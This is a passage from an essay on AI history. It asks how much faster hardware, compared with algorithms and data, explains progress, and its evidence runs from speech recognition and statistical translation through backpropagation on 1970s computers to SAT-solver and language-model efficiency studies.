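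Harpy had the lowest published error rate in the ARPA programme, though Jelinek remembered Baker's Dragon as clearly the best recogniser. The results in 1976 didn't show which method would last, because Dragon's use of probabilities proved more important to later systems. Lowerre had removed the probabilities from Dragon's network when he built Harpy, and later systems put them back and learned them from recordings.

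Baker later founded a company whose dictation program for desktop computers took 15 years to develop. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), Baker, Reddy and a co-author attribute its success mainly to simplified methods that ran in real time on the computers customers already had. The article also says that the basic algorithms for learning and search had "not changed substantially in 40 years", while the computing power for training had grown a millionfold and the recordings had reached millions of hours. Speech is still a weaker example than chess for the hardware explanation, mainly because of neural networks, which the article credits with a significant drop in errors and which replaced most of the older methods within a few years.

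By 2017, systems from Microsoft and IBM got about 5% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, about as many as professional transcribers. In 2025, the best freely available models got under 2% of words wrong when people read aloud, and about 10% in recorded meetings, where speakers interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone. Pierce was right that listeners rely on their knowledge of the language, but he overestimated how much intelligence speech recognition requires. The dictation programs of the 1990s understood nothing and were still useful to people who spoke clearly in a quiet room.

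### The box in the pen

Translation seemed to require understanding even more clearly. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on it at MIT in the early 1950s, and in 1960 he published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation is not feasible. His example is a scrap of a children's story. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or a playpen, and many languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly. His argument goes roughly like this:

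1. A high-quality translation has to use the right sense of "pen".
2. Grammar does not settle which sense is right, and neither do the neighbouring words. Readers settle it because they know roughly how big toy boxes, pens and playpens are.
3. A translation machine therefore needs this kind of knowledge about everything people write about.
4. People would have to give the machine this knowledge in the form of a "universal encyclopedia", and there is no end to the facts it would have to contain.

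Bar-Hillel called the encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". He did not oppose all machine translation, and recommended that people and machines share the work.

ALPAC, the committee that ended most American funding in 1966, had a more practical objection. Under its chairman, Pierce, it found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much, and that there was no shortage of translators. These findings were a good reason to stop buying machine translations, but little evidence about whether machines could ever translate well. The blog Earning My Turns (2008) calls it strange that Pierce, who knew communication theory, missed the approach that later worked. Like most linguists at the time, the committee expected progress to come from detailed theories of grammar.

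In 1987 Jelinek's group applied its speech formula to translation. To translate from French, the program searches for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E), as if the author had thought in English and the French text F were a garbled version. It again estimates P(E) by counting English words. To estimate P(F | E), it has to learn which words correspond, which it can do without a dictionary if it has many sentences that appear in both languages. The group got these from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which were published in English and French.

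In the simplest version of the learning procedure, the program starts by treating every word pairing between a phrase and its translation as equally likely. If the collection contains "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower", then "la" could mean "the", "house" or "flower". But "la" occurs with "the" twice and with each of the others only once, so the program raises the probability that "la" means "the". On the next pass, it matches "the" mostly with "la", which makes "maison" a better match for "house". After several passes, the program has a rough dictionary with a probability for each entry.

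When the IBM group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that by 1950 researchers had "universally recognized" the statistical approach as mistaken. The reviewer, whom Jelinek quotes, added that the "crude force of computers is not science." The mathematician Warren Weaver had indeed proposed a statistical approach in 1949. Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and two other members of the group answered in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) that any attempt on the computers of Weaver's day was "surely doomed to computational starvation".

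That was true in 1949, but it was much less true in 1976. With 100,000 pairs of ten-word sentences, each pass has to consider 10 million pairings of words. At 100 instructions per pairing, a 1 MIPS computer would finish a pass in about 17 minutes. With 1,000 words in each language, the dictionary would need up to a million entries, about four times as many as fit in a PDP-10's main memory, so the program would have had to work more slowly from disk. Finding the best English sentence for a new French one would also have been slow. Still, a patient group could have tried the simplest version of the method more than ten years earlier, if it had 100,000 computer-readable translated sentences and a reason to think the method might work.

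Bar-Hillel's argument still applied to IBM's method. A program that considers only the previous two words has "in the" as its context for "pen", which gives it no information about boxes. The statistical systems of the following 25 years often produced useful translations, but they also often made exactly the kind of error he described.

The neural language models of 2025 and 2026 translate the story of Little John correctly. This alone proves little, because linguists have discussed the sentence for more than sixty years and it must appear many times in the models' training text. Their success on less familiar puzzles of the same kind, such as Winograd's sentences about the councilmen, is better evidence. So are the results of the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, where professional evaluators marked errors in translations of whole documents chosen to be difficult. General-purpose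 language models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best systems for most of the languages.

The fourth premise failed. Nobody had to enter the sizes of pens and toy boxes. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and people's sentences about pens, boxes and playpens contain enough information to show which fits inside which. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody could compile the encyclopedia, but people had already written most of it in ordinary prose, for other reasons. The encyclopedia also did not have to be complete, because a translator only needs to know enough about the world to choose between a few meanings, and can get some of those choices wrong.

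The other steps have survived fairly well, including the second, that the neighbouring words are not sufficient. The model works only from words, but the neighbouring words are sufficient for it only because it has already learned a great deal from other texts. A program with just a dictionary, a grammar and the story of Little John still couldn't choose the right meaning, which was Bar-Hillel's point.

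### Writing the encyclopedia by hand

Some researchers did try to write the encyclopedia, starting with very small worlds. Winograd's program SHRDLU, at MIT, simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a robot arm to move them. A user could type a request in English to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. The program worked out what "one" and "it" referred to, planned the moves and could later explain why it had made them. Such a program stored the size and position of every object, so it could have solved Bar-Hillel's puzzle if its simulated world had included a toy box, a pen and a playpen.

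SHRDLU could do this because Winograd had entered every fact about the table himself, which was possible only because he had invented the program's world.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about a billion dollars, tested whether more computing would help programs based on hand-written knowledge. It aimed in part to scale up expert systems from about 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history of the initiative, faster hardware arrived but the expert systems "didn't scale". They ran into the combinatorial explosion and could not handle raw data such as pictures and sound. Writing the rules was also too slow. An early medical system called MYCIN had taken twenty person-years for 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take more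 than 1,200 person-years.

The initiative had some success with expert systems. The review mentions a planning program that reportedly saved the military more during the first Gulf War than the whole initiative had cost. Like DENDRAL, that program had a narrow job. DARPA also supported speech recognition based on probabilities, which the review counts among the successes. DARPA therefore funded both approaches in the same decade, and the programs that learned from data gained more from the new machines.

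Cyc was a much longer attempt, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people enter the facts that nobody bothers to write in books. Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017 his team had entered 24.5 million rules about 1.5 million terms, and IEEE Spectrum described the project as "still nowhere near" general intelligence.

If each rule takes up 100 bytes, the whole collection comes to about 2.5 gigabytes. That fits easily on an ordinary laptop, but it is roughly 2,000 times the main memory of a PDP-10, so nobody could have tried it in the 1970s. For its last twenty years or so, Cyc had far more computing power than any AI laboratory of the 1970s, so lack of speed or memory is no longer a believable explanation for its failure. It is much more likely that hand-written rules were the wrong method for common sense, as Dreyfus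 had argued, than that Cyc had too few of them. The second explanation is hard to disprove, but the number of rules had already grown to almost a hundred times Lenat's early estimate.

### Where the data came from

The finished programs often came closer to fitting on 1970s machines than their dates suggest. In 2019 Google put an 80-megabyte recogniser for general dictation on its phones. A large disk drive of the mid-1970s could have stored it, but it would have run extremely slowly because it is about 70 times too big for a PDP-10's main memory. Nor could anyone have produced it then. One hour of speech, at 16,000 measurements a second and two bytes each, takes up 115 megabytes, which would have filled most or all of such a drive. A million hours would have needed more than half a million drives.

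The mathematics was available much earlier. In 1967, Andrew Viterbi published the search method that IBM later used, and by 1972 Leonard Baum and his colleagues had worked out how to learn the probabilities. Part of the delay came from researchers who thought that counting words was beneath them or could not work. A good system would have made that opinion harder to hold, but building one required data.

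Plenty of text existed in the 1970s, but it was on paper, and somebody had to type it into a computer. Albert Tangora, after whom IBM named its speech recogniser, typed 8,840 correct words in an hour in 1923. At his speed, one typist would need about 1,100 hours to type 10 million words. A laboratory could have afforded that, and 10 million words would have been enough for a useful count of word sequences. The largest language models of 2024 were trained on roughly 10 trillion words, which would take the same typist more than 500,000 working years.

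Cheap computing solved this problem almost by accident. Once offices, newspapers and parliaments wrote and printed with computers, their text was already digital, and the web then made much of it free to copy. IEEE Spectrum notes that neural network researchers in the 1990s had a theory and increasingly fast machines, but too little digital data for most uses. Phones made speech data easier to collect too. When people search by voice and then tap a result, they provide a recording and a good hint about what they said, without companies paying anyone to transcribe it.

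Useful data also took money and organisation. In 1987 Jelinek persuaded DARPA to back a national collection of text and recordings, which became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania. His group also paid for a large set of English sentences with their grammar marked. He used housewives in Lancaster as annotators because he wanted quantity and expected their mistakes to cancel out. Liberman thinks Jelinek's greatest contribution was to make researchers test competing methods against each other (*Fred Jelinek*, 2010). Shared recordings made this possible, because groups that tested on different speakers couldn't tell whose program was better.

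The need for data complicates the hardware explanation. With a computer from 2026, researchers in Moravec's laboratory in 1976 could have run Harpy in an instant, tried thousands of designs for a speech program, and trained IBM's simplest translation model in seconds on whatever text their typists had entered. They could not have trained a modern language model, because there was no web to copy text from. A funder could buy a laboratory a faster machine, but the text and recordings came from billions of people who used cheap computers and phones for their own purposes.

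## Could neural networks have been trained on 1970s computers?

A small neural network needs far less data and computing than a language model, and by 1974 somebody had worked out how to train one. The laboratories of the time missed an opportunity only if the method could have run on their computers in a reasonable time, the trained network would have been useful, and somebody had a reason to try it before knowing that it would work.

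### The limits of a single layer

Many AI researchers thought they had a good reason not to try training neural networks. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines with a layer of fixed detectors, each responding to part of a picture. An output unit multiplies each detector's signal by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt had already shown that his learning procedure would eventually find weights that do a task if any exist, but for some simple tasks none exist.

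The standard example is exclusive-or. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit receives the inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. It has to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs 0: the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so θ is at least 0.
- Only the first input 1: the unit must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- Only the second input 1: the unit must fire, so w₂ > θ.
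- Both inputs 1: the unit must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ is at most θ.

Adding the two middle conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also more than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so no amount of training or computing power can find them.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With weights of 1 on the inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit gets all four cases right. Neural network researchers knew this by 1961, eight years before the book.

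Minsky and Papert's theorems were about whole pictures. They proved that a perceptron of this kind can't tell whether the number of black points in a picture is odd or even unless it has a detector that looks at every point, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of evidence. They also proved that a perceptron whose detectors each see only a small area can't tell whether a figure is in one piece. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces, whose ends act as the inputs to an exclusive-or. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it even further, so the perceptron wrongly reports a connected figure.

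Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He added that no perceptron enthusiast considered the single-layer machine typical. But Minsky and Papert also had practical objections, which bear on the hardware explanation. For some tasks, the training time grows even faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. They wrote that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but much worse on harder ones, and that this "isn't usually improved much by increasing the size and running time".

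Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They noted that "a universal computer could be built entirely out of linear threshold modules" (quoted in Quotewise), so such networks can in principle compute anything a computer can, but nobody had a good way to train them. On extending their work to these networks, they offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The judgement did turn out to be wrong, but that description is too harsh because they had made clear that they were guessing.

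According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the theorems were correct, but other researchers misread them and nearly abandoned neural networks for more than a decade. But the retreat had begun earlier. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford spent the early 1960s looking for a way to train several layers. He recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and by about 1966 he had moved to adaptive antennas, where a single adjustable layer worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute turned from neural networks to Shakey the robot. Both groups lacked an algorithm for training several layers, and a faster PDP-10 would not have provided one.

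### How backpropagation works

The difficulty is assigning blame. When a network gives a wrong answer, a program can easily see how to correct the weights that lead into the output unit. It is much less clear what to do about a weight two layers back, which affects the output only through other units. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error:

1. The program runs an example through the network. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a smooth S-shaped curve, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.
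2. It compares the output with the right answer and calculates an error, usually the square of the difference.
3. It calculates how much the error would change if each output unit's signal rose slightly.
4. It uses these figures to calculate the same thing for the units one layer back, and repeats this until it reaches the first layer.
5. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example.

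The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose that raising a middle unit's signal by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, and that raising one of the weights into that unit by 0.01 would raise its signal by 0.005. The chain rule multiplies the two rates, 2 and 0.5, to get 1. Raising the weight by 0.01 would therefore raise the error by 0.01, so the program lowers the weight. Mathematicians call the whole procedure gradient descent because it moves downhill on a landscape where height is the error and each weight is a direction. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) describes it in these terms.

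A program could also find these slopes without backpropagation, by changing one weight slightly at a time and running the network again. With 10,000 weights, that takes 10,000 extra runs for every example. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass. *Who invented backpropagation?* says this pass takes about as much computation as the forward one. Twice as much is a safer estimate, because the program needs a slope for every weight as well as for every unit. One round of training then takes about as much computation as three forward runs, however many weights there are.

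The smooth curve is essential. The output of Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually made no difference to the output, and there was no slope to follow. Slow computers may have encouraged this choice, because when every signal is 0 or 1, a program can add up the weights without multiplying.

### Who found it, and when

By the 1960s, engineers who planned the paths of rockets and aircraft were using mathematics very similar to backpropagation. *backstory of backpropagation* argues that generalising their methods slightly would have produced the algorithm.

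Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient backward calculation in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which included Fortran code. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations and didn't mention neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish and never published, but a paper in English followed in 1976. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) traces backpropagation to this thesis and dates its application to neural networks to 1982. In 1973, Stuart Dreyfus used the same kind of calculation to adjust the settings of control systems.

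Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. He recalled that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky told him it was not promising. In 1972 he wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron, but a Harvard scientist told him it was not enough for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead applied the method to forecasting nationalism and included a few remarks about neural networks.

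David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986. Two other researchers had independently reached similar methods at about the same time, and Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos. In 1988 Papert criticized the new demonstrations because he thought they solved toy problems. He wrote that they ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease", which supports the idea that the hardware had been adequate.

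### A transformer on a PDP-11

Programmers have since tested Papert's claim on the old machines. Xortran, written in Fortran IV for the IBM 1130 (1965) and the PDP-11/20 (1970), trains a small network to compute exclusive-or by backpropagation. In March 2026, the programmer dbrll went further with *ATTN/11*, which trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a PDP-11/34A. The program had to fit into 32 kilobytes of memory on this small computer from the later 1970s.

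The task is to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. An ordinary program does this trivially, as Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* points out. The transformer has to learn from examples that the first digit belongs in the last place, the second in the second-last, and so on, whatever the digits are. It uses a mechanism called attention. For each place in the answer, it scores all eight places in the input, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and mixes information from the eight places in those proportions. After training, the last place in the answer should get nearly all its information from the first place in the input.

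The network has a single layer of attention and 1,216 parameters (adjustable numbers). Its first version, written in Fortran, used one learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves a weight, for the whole network. Each step took 15 seconds, and training needed 1,500 steps. dbrll estimated that this would take about 6.5 hours on the real machine and possibly a week on the IBM 1130. Choosing separate learning rates by hand for different parts of the network cut training to 600 steps and about 2.5 hours.

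The final version is written in assembly language, which gives the programmer direct control over the machine's instructions. The PDP-11 had no hardware for calculating with decimal fractions, so the program stores fractions as scaled whole numbers, with more precision for the corrections than for the signals. It looks up exponentials in a table of 256 entries instead of calculating them. The program uses 19.2 kilobytes of memory. It learned the task perfectly in 350 steps, which took 5.5 minutes.

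Most of this saving came from making each step about 16 times faster. Programmers in the 1970s could have done the same, because they knew how to write efficient assembly code and use lookup tables. The separate learning rates relied more on later knowledge, since dbrll chose them to imitate Adam, a popular modern method that adjusts the rate for every weight automatically but would have tripled the memory for the parameters. The transformer dates from 2017. dbrll also worked out the number formats on a modern computer before writing any assembly code, and had some help from AI tools. The 5.5 minutes therefore leave out most of the computing used to develop the program, as McCarthy's two days for a single picture did.

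A laboratory that wanted to train a small neural network in the 1970s could have done it. Even the unimproved version would have finished overnight, in 6.5 hours. dbrll considers that unacceptable for the 1970s, since people shared the machines and computing time was expensive, but Reddy's group spent 13 hours building Harpy's network on a much more costly computer.

### Reading postcodes at a million operations a second

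The US Postal Service needed machines that could read handwritten digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to do this by backpropagation, using digits from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The training set had 7,291 digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. After 23 passes through it, the network misread 5% of 2,007 new digits. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

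Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt this network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and got an error rate of 4.1%. His version has 9,760 parameters and needs about 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, to read a digit. That makes it possible to calculate how long the training would take on a computer that does a million multiplications or additions a second:

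64,000 × 2 operations × 3 for the backward pass × 167,693 examples shown = 64 billion operations, or 18 hours.

A real 1 MIPS computer would take longer, because it also uses instructions to fetch numbers and keep track of loops. The Sun workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, so its three days suggest about a month at 1 MIPS. ATTN/11's matrix sizes imply about 20 million operations in 5.5 minutes, or 60,000 a second. At that speed, the digit reader would train in 12 days, which is between the other two estimates.

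Memory would not have prevented training this network on a PDP-10. The parameters take up less than 4% of the machine's main memory. The images don't all fit at one byte per pixel, but the program uses them in a fixed order and could have read them from disk. One person could have labelled all 7,291 digits in a day or two. Training without backpropagation, by nudging each weight separately, would have taken more than 3,000 times as much computation, or more than six and a half years even at the ideal speed.

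The trained network would have been much less impressive in use. At a million operations a second, it would have needed 0.13 seconds to read a digit, or about two-thirds of a second for a five-digit postcode. With the overheads of a real machine, the postcode would have taken something like 10 to 25 seconds. A postal clerk was faster, and the computer cost half a million dollars. One of the largest scientific computers could have kept up with the clerk, but it cost around $10 million.

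Accuracy was a problem too. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a closely related network that got its error rate on handwritten digits down to 1% only by rejecting 9% of them. If the rejected digits were spread at random, a clerk would still have to deal with nearly four in ten five-digit postcodes. Contractors had already found the postcode on each envelope and separated its digits, which the paper calls very hard tasks in themselves. A signal-processing chip that could do 12.5 million multiply-and-add operations a second made the system practical. With the chip in a personal computer, the system read 10 to 12 digits a second from a camera.

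Karpathy then tried to improve the 1989 network with later techniques. He changed the way it measured error and adjusted its weights, shifted the training images by a pixel to get more variety, and randomly switched off some units during training so that the network relied less on any one of them. Together these changes cut the mistakes from 82 to 32. They also made training almost four times as long, or about four months on a 1 MIPS machine. Also training the network on nearly seven times as many images brought the mistakes down to 24. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

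A digit reader in 1976 would therefore have been a good demonstration but a poor product. It might have suited a job with few digits and no urgency, if the user did not have to pay for the computer.

### Training a language model

Better programming would not have come close to making language models trainable on 1970s computers. Karpathy notes that these models can have trillions of parameters. Training one with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion words would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, assuming six for each parameter and word (a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and twice as many operations in the backward pass).

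| Network | Operations to train it | Time at a million operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| ATTN/11 | 20 million | 20 seconds |
| Digit reader of 1989 | 64 billion | 18 hours |
| Language model with a trillion parameters | 60 trillion trillion | 1.9 trillion years |

The last figure is about 140 times the age of the universe. Companies keep the details of their best models secret, but even if this estimate is 100 times too high, training would still have taken longer than the age of the universe. Even if the trained model had been available in 1976, a PDP-10 could not have stored it and would have needed 23 days to produce each word.

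A laboratory could have trained a language model with 200,000 parameters, which would have nearly filled a PDP-10's main memory. Training on 10 million words, which the laboratory could have paid typists to enter, would have taken about four and a half months at the ideal speed. But with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, storing just 40 numbers for each word would have used up all the parameters. The model would probably have predicted words about as well as a table of word counts, while requiring many times the computation.

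### Could anyone have known?

Werbos had the method in the early 1970s, and the computers of the time could run it. Minsky later told an interviewer why he had not been interested when they met. He called the idea "trivial" and said it typically needed 100,000 repetitions. He also expected it to get stuck at a point where every small change makes the error worse, even though a much better solution exists further away. He added that the computers of 1970 were "perhaps too slow and expensive".

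His figure of 100,000 repetitions was about right, since the digit reader needed 167,693. That much computer time would have been expensive but affordable. His fear that training would get stuck was also reasonable, because earlier hill-climbing programs had failed and no theory ruled it out. Only experiments could show that getting stuck seldom ruins the result.

Small experiments would have been easy but not very persuasive. A network that learned exclusive-or would have shown that several layers could be trained, which Widrow had not managed to do. It would not have shown that the method works on anything larger, and Minsky and Papert had warned against experiments that ignore what happens when "the small model is scaled up to a usable size". In this case, small problems turned out to make the method look less capable than it was. Le Cun and colleagues found that their network coped with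 its larger task "far better than one would expect just from extrapolating" from small artificial problems.

Even a training run that was going well could look like a failure. Halfway through training, at step 150, ATTN/11 got only 27% of the digits right, hardly better than the 22% it got at step 50. By step 300 it got 98%. A researcher in 1976 who didn't expect that improvement and was paying for the computer by the hour might well have stopped the run early.

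The digit reader would have been much better evidence, but finding its design would have taken many attempts. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that a network with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer would have far too many parameters to work well on new digits. They made groups of units share the same weights, so that each group detected the same feature everywhere in the image. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters. Minsky and Papert had written that fast learning "presupposes some significant prior structure", and weight sharing is a good example. If a research team had needed 50 attempts, at between 18 hours and a month each, the training alone would have taken a PDP-10 between five weeks and four years, compared with an hour and a quarter on Karpathy's laptop.

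A determined group with its own computer could have managed the faster end of that range. It would also have needed money, and Papert thought that anyone who proposed backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s "wouldn't have gotten much funding". Slow hardware was one of several obstacles. The first was that almost nobody working on neural networks knew the algorithm. Those who heard about it from Werbos had reasons to doubt it, and slow computers made those doubts hard to test.

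Cheap computers removed that expense in the 1980s. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes a writer who in 1989 credited the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, more computing power and better learning methods. The main learning method was at least fifteen years old by then. LeCun wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software had "greatly influenced" the field's progress. His own training run took three days on a workstation, so he could change the design and try again the same week.

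## How much of the later progress came from faster hardware?

The chess swap experiments, which ran old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones, mostly used simulated computers or covered only a few years. A cleaner swap experiment used real machines twenty years apart to study satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all be met.

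### Old solvers on a new machine

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared a Pentium III computer from 1999 with a machine from 2019 whose processor ran at about six times the clock speed and did more in each cycle. They ran six satisfiability programs, called solvers, on both machines with the same 200 problems, allowing 900 seconds for each problem.

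| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The best old solver on the new machine solved 93 problems, and the best new solver on the old machine solved 106. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. The test put the new machine at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and left out solvers that use several processors at once. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and a different set might have changed the result.

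All these solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and back up when they reach a contradiction. This basic method dates from the early 1960s. Solvers since the late 1990s also learn from each contradiction. Suppose a solver has made A, B, C and D true, runs into a contradiction, and traces it to A and C alone. It adds "A and C are not both true" to its list of conditions and never tries that combination again, whatever the values of the other variables.

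The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of both kinds in a uniform style, and Fichte and colleagues tested those too. His version of the 1960s method solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one. His version that learns from contradictions solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one. Twenty years of hardware progress therefore did not help the method researchers had in the 1970s, as Lighthill would have expected, but it let the successor to that method solve 67 more problems.

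Results from the old machine would also have misled researchers about which solver to develop further. On that machine, siege did worst of the six solvers in the table, solving half as many problems as Grasp, but it easily beat Grasp on the new one. MapleSat19 won the main solver competition of 2019, but came well behind Glucose on the old machine. Fichte's group had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat19's programmers had tuned it for modern hardware.

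### Why nobody can divide the credit

With the old solvers on the old machine, the best result was 73. With both new, it was 195, a gain of 122 problems. If the new machine comes first, it adds 20 problems and the new solvers then add 102, so hardware gets 16% of the credit. If the new solvers come first, they add 33 and the new machine then adds 89, so hardware gets 73%. Both calculations are correct, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either order. The gain really has three parts:

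122 = 20 (new machine alone) + 33 (new solvers alone) + 69 (only with both).

More than half of the improvement, 69 problems, needed both changes, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Under another scoring method, a problem counts as solved if any solver of that generation solves it. The gain is then 111 problems, split into three equal parts of 37.

Economists and statisticians often handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. It would credit hardware with 45% of the 122 problems and the solvers with 55%. This divides the credit fairly, but the 45% doesn't predict the effect of improving only the hardware, which would have produced 16% of the gain.

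Two improvements can also overlap, so that their combined benefit is smaller than their separate benefits suggest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) trained small language models, combining the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Newer text let a model reach the same test scores with 12 times less computing, and newer methods with 3.7 times less. Multiplying these savings would give a total of about 44 times, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han give for both together implies only about 15 times.

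### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute later programs need to reach a fixed level of performance. (Compute is the total number of operations used in training or running a program.) In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, a neural network that had won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, better methods could match it with 44 times less compute, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Chips that double in speed every two years would have improved about 11-fold between 2012 and 2019.

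*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. That amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over the period. The compute used for training grew even more, by a factor of roughly ten million. Faster chips explain only part of this growth, since doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in a decade. Much of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, so a large share of what people call hardware progress was growth in spending.

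The figure of 22,000 is less reliable than it looks. Ho's group estimated how much performance improves with larger networks and more text, and credited the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that companies choose how much text to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If companies with better algorithms use less text, the method will underestimate the benefit of text and overestimate the contribution of algorithms. The exponent that describes the benefit of more text is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho's group got about 0.04. Their formula divides by this exponent, so their estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and adds that the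 bias could also be in the opposite direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a member of Ho's group called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still thought that efficiency probably improves severalfold each year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. By a Shapley calculation, compute explained 32% of the differences in their scores on a broad test of academic knowledge. For the best models, it accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic advances shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Yet the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold among the major developers. Hardware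 therefore looks like the main reason the best models improved, while better algorithms look like the main reason that matching an older model's performance now takes less compute.

These percentages also depend on the assumption, in the model Mertens and colleagues used, that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This appears to be false for some of the most important inventions.

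### Methods that pay only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes, including the switch to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The total stayed below 100 even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the group did not test, such as better training text.

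They found most of the missing progress by comparing networks of different sizes. Before transformers, the usual network for language was the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models and, even for an early type of transformer, 352-fold at the scale of 2023 models. Including the other improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold, much closer to 22,000.

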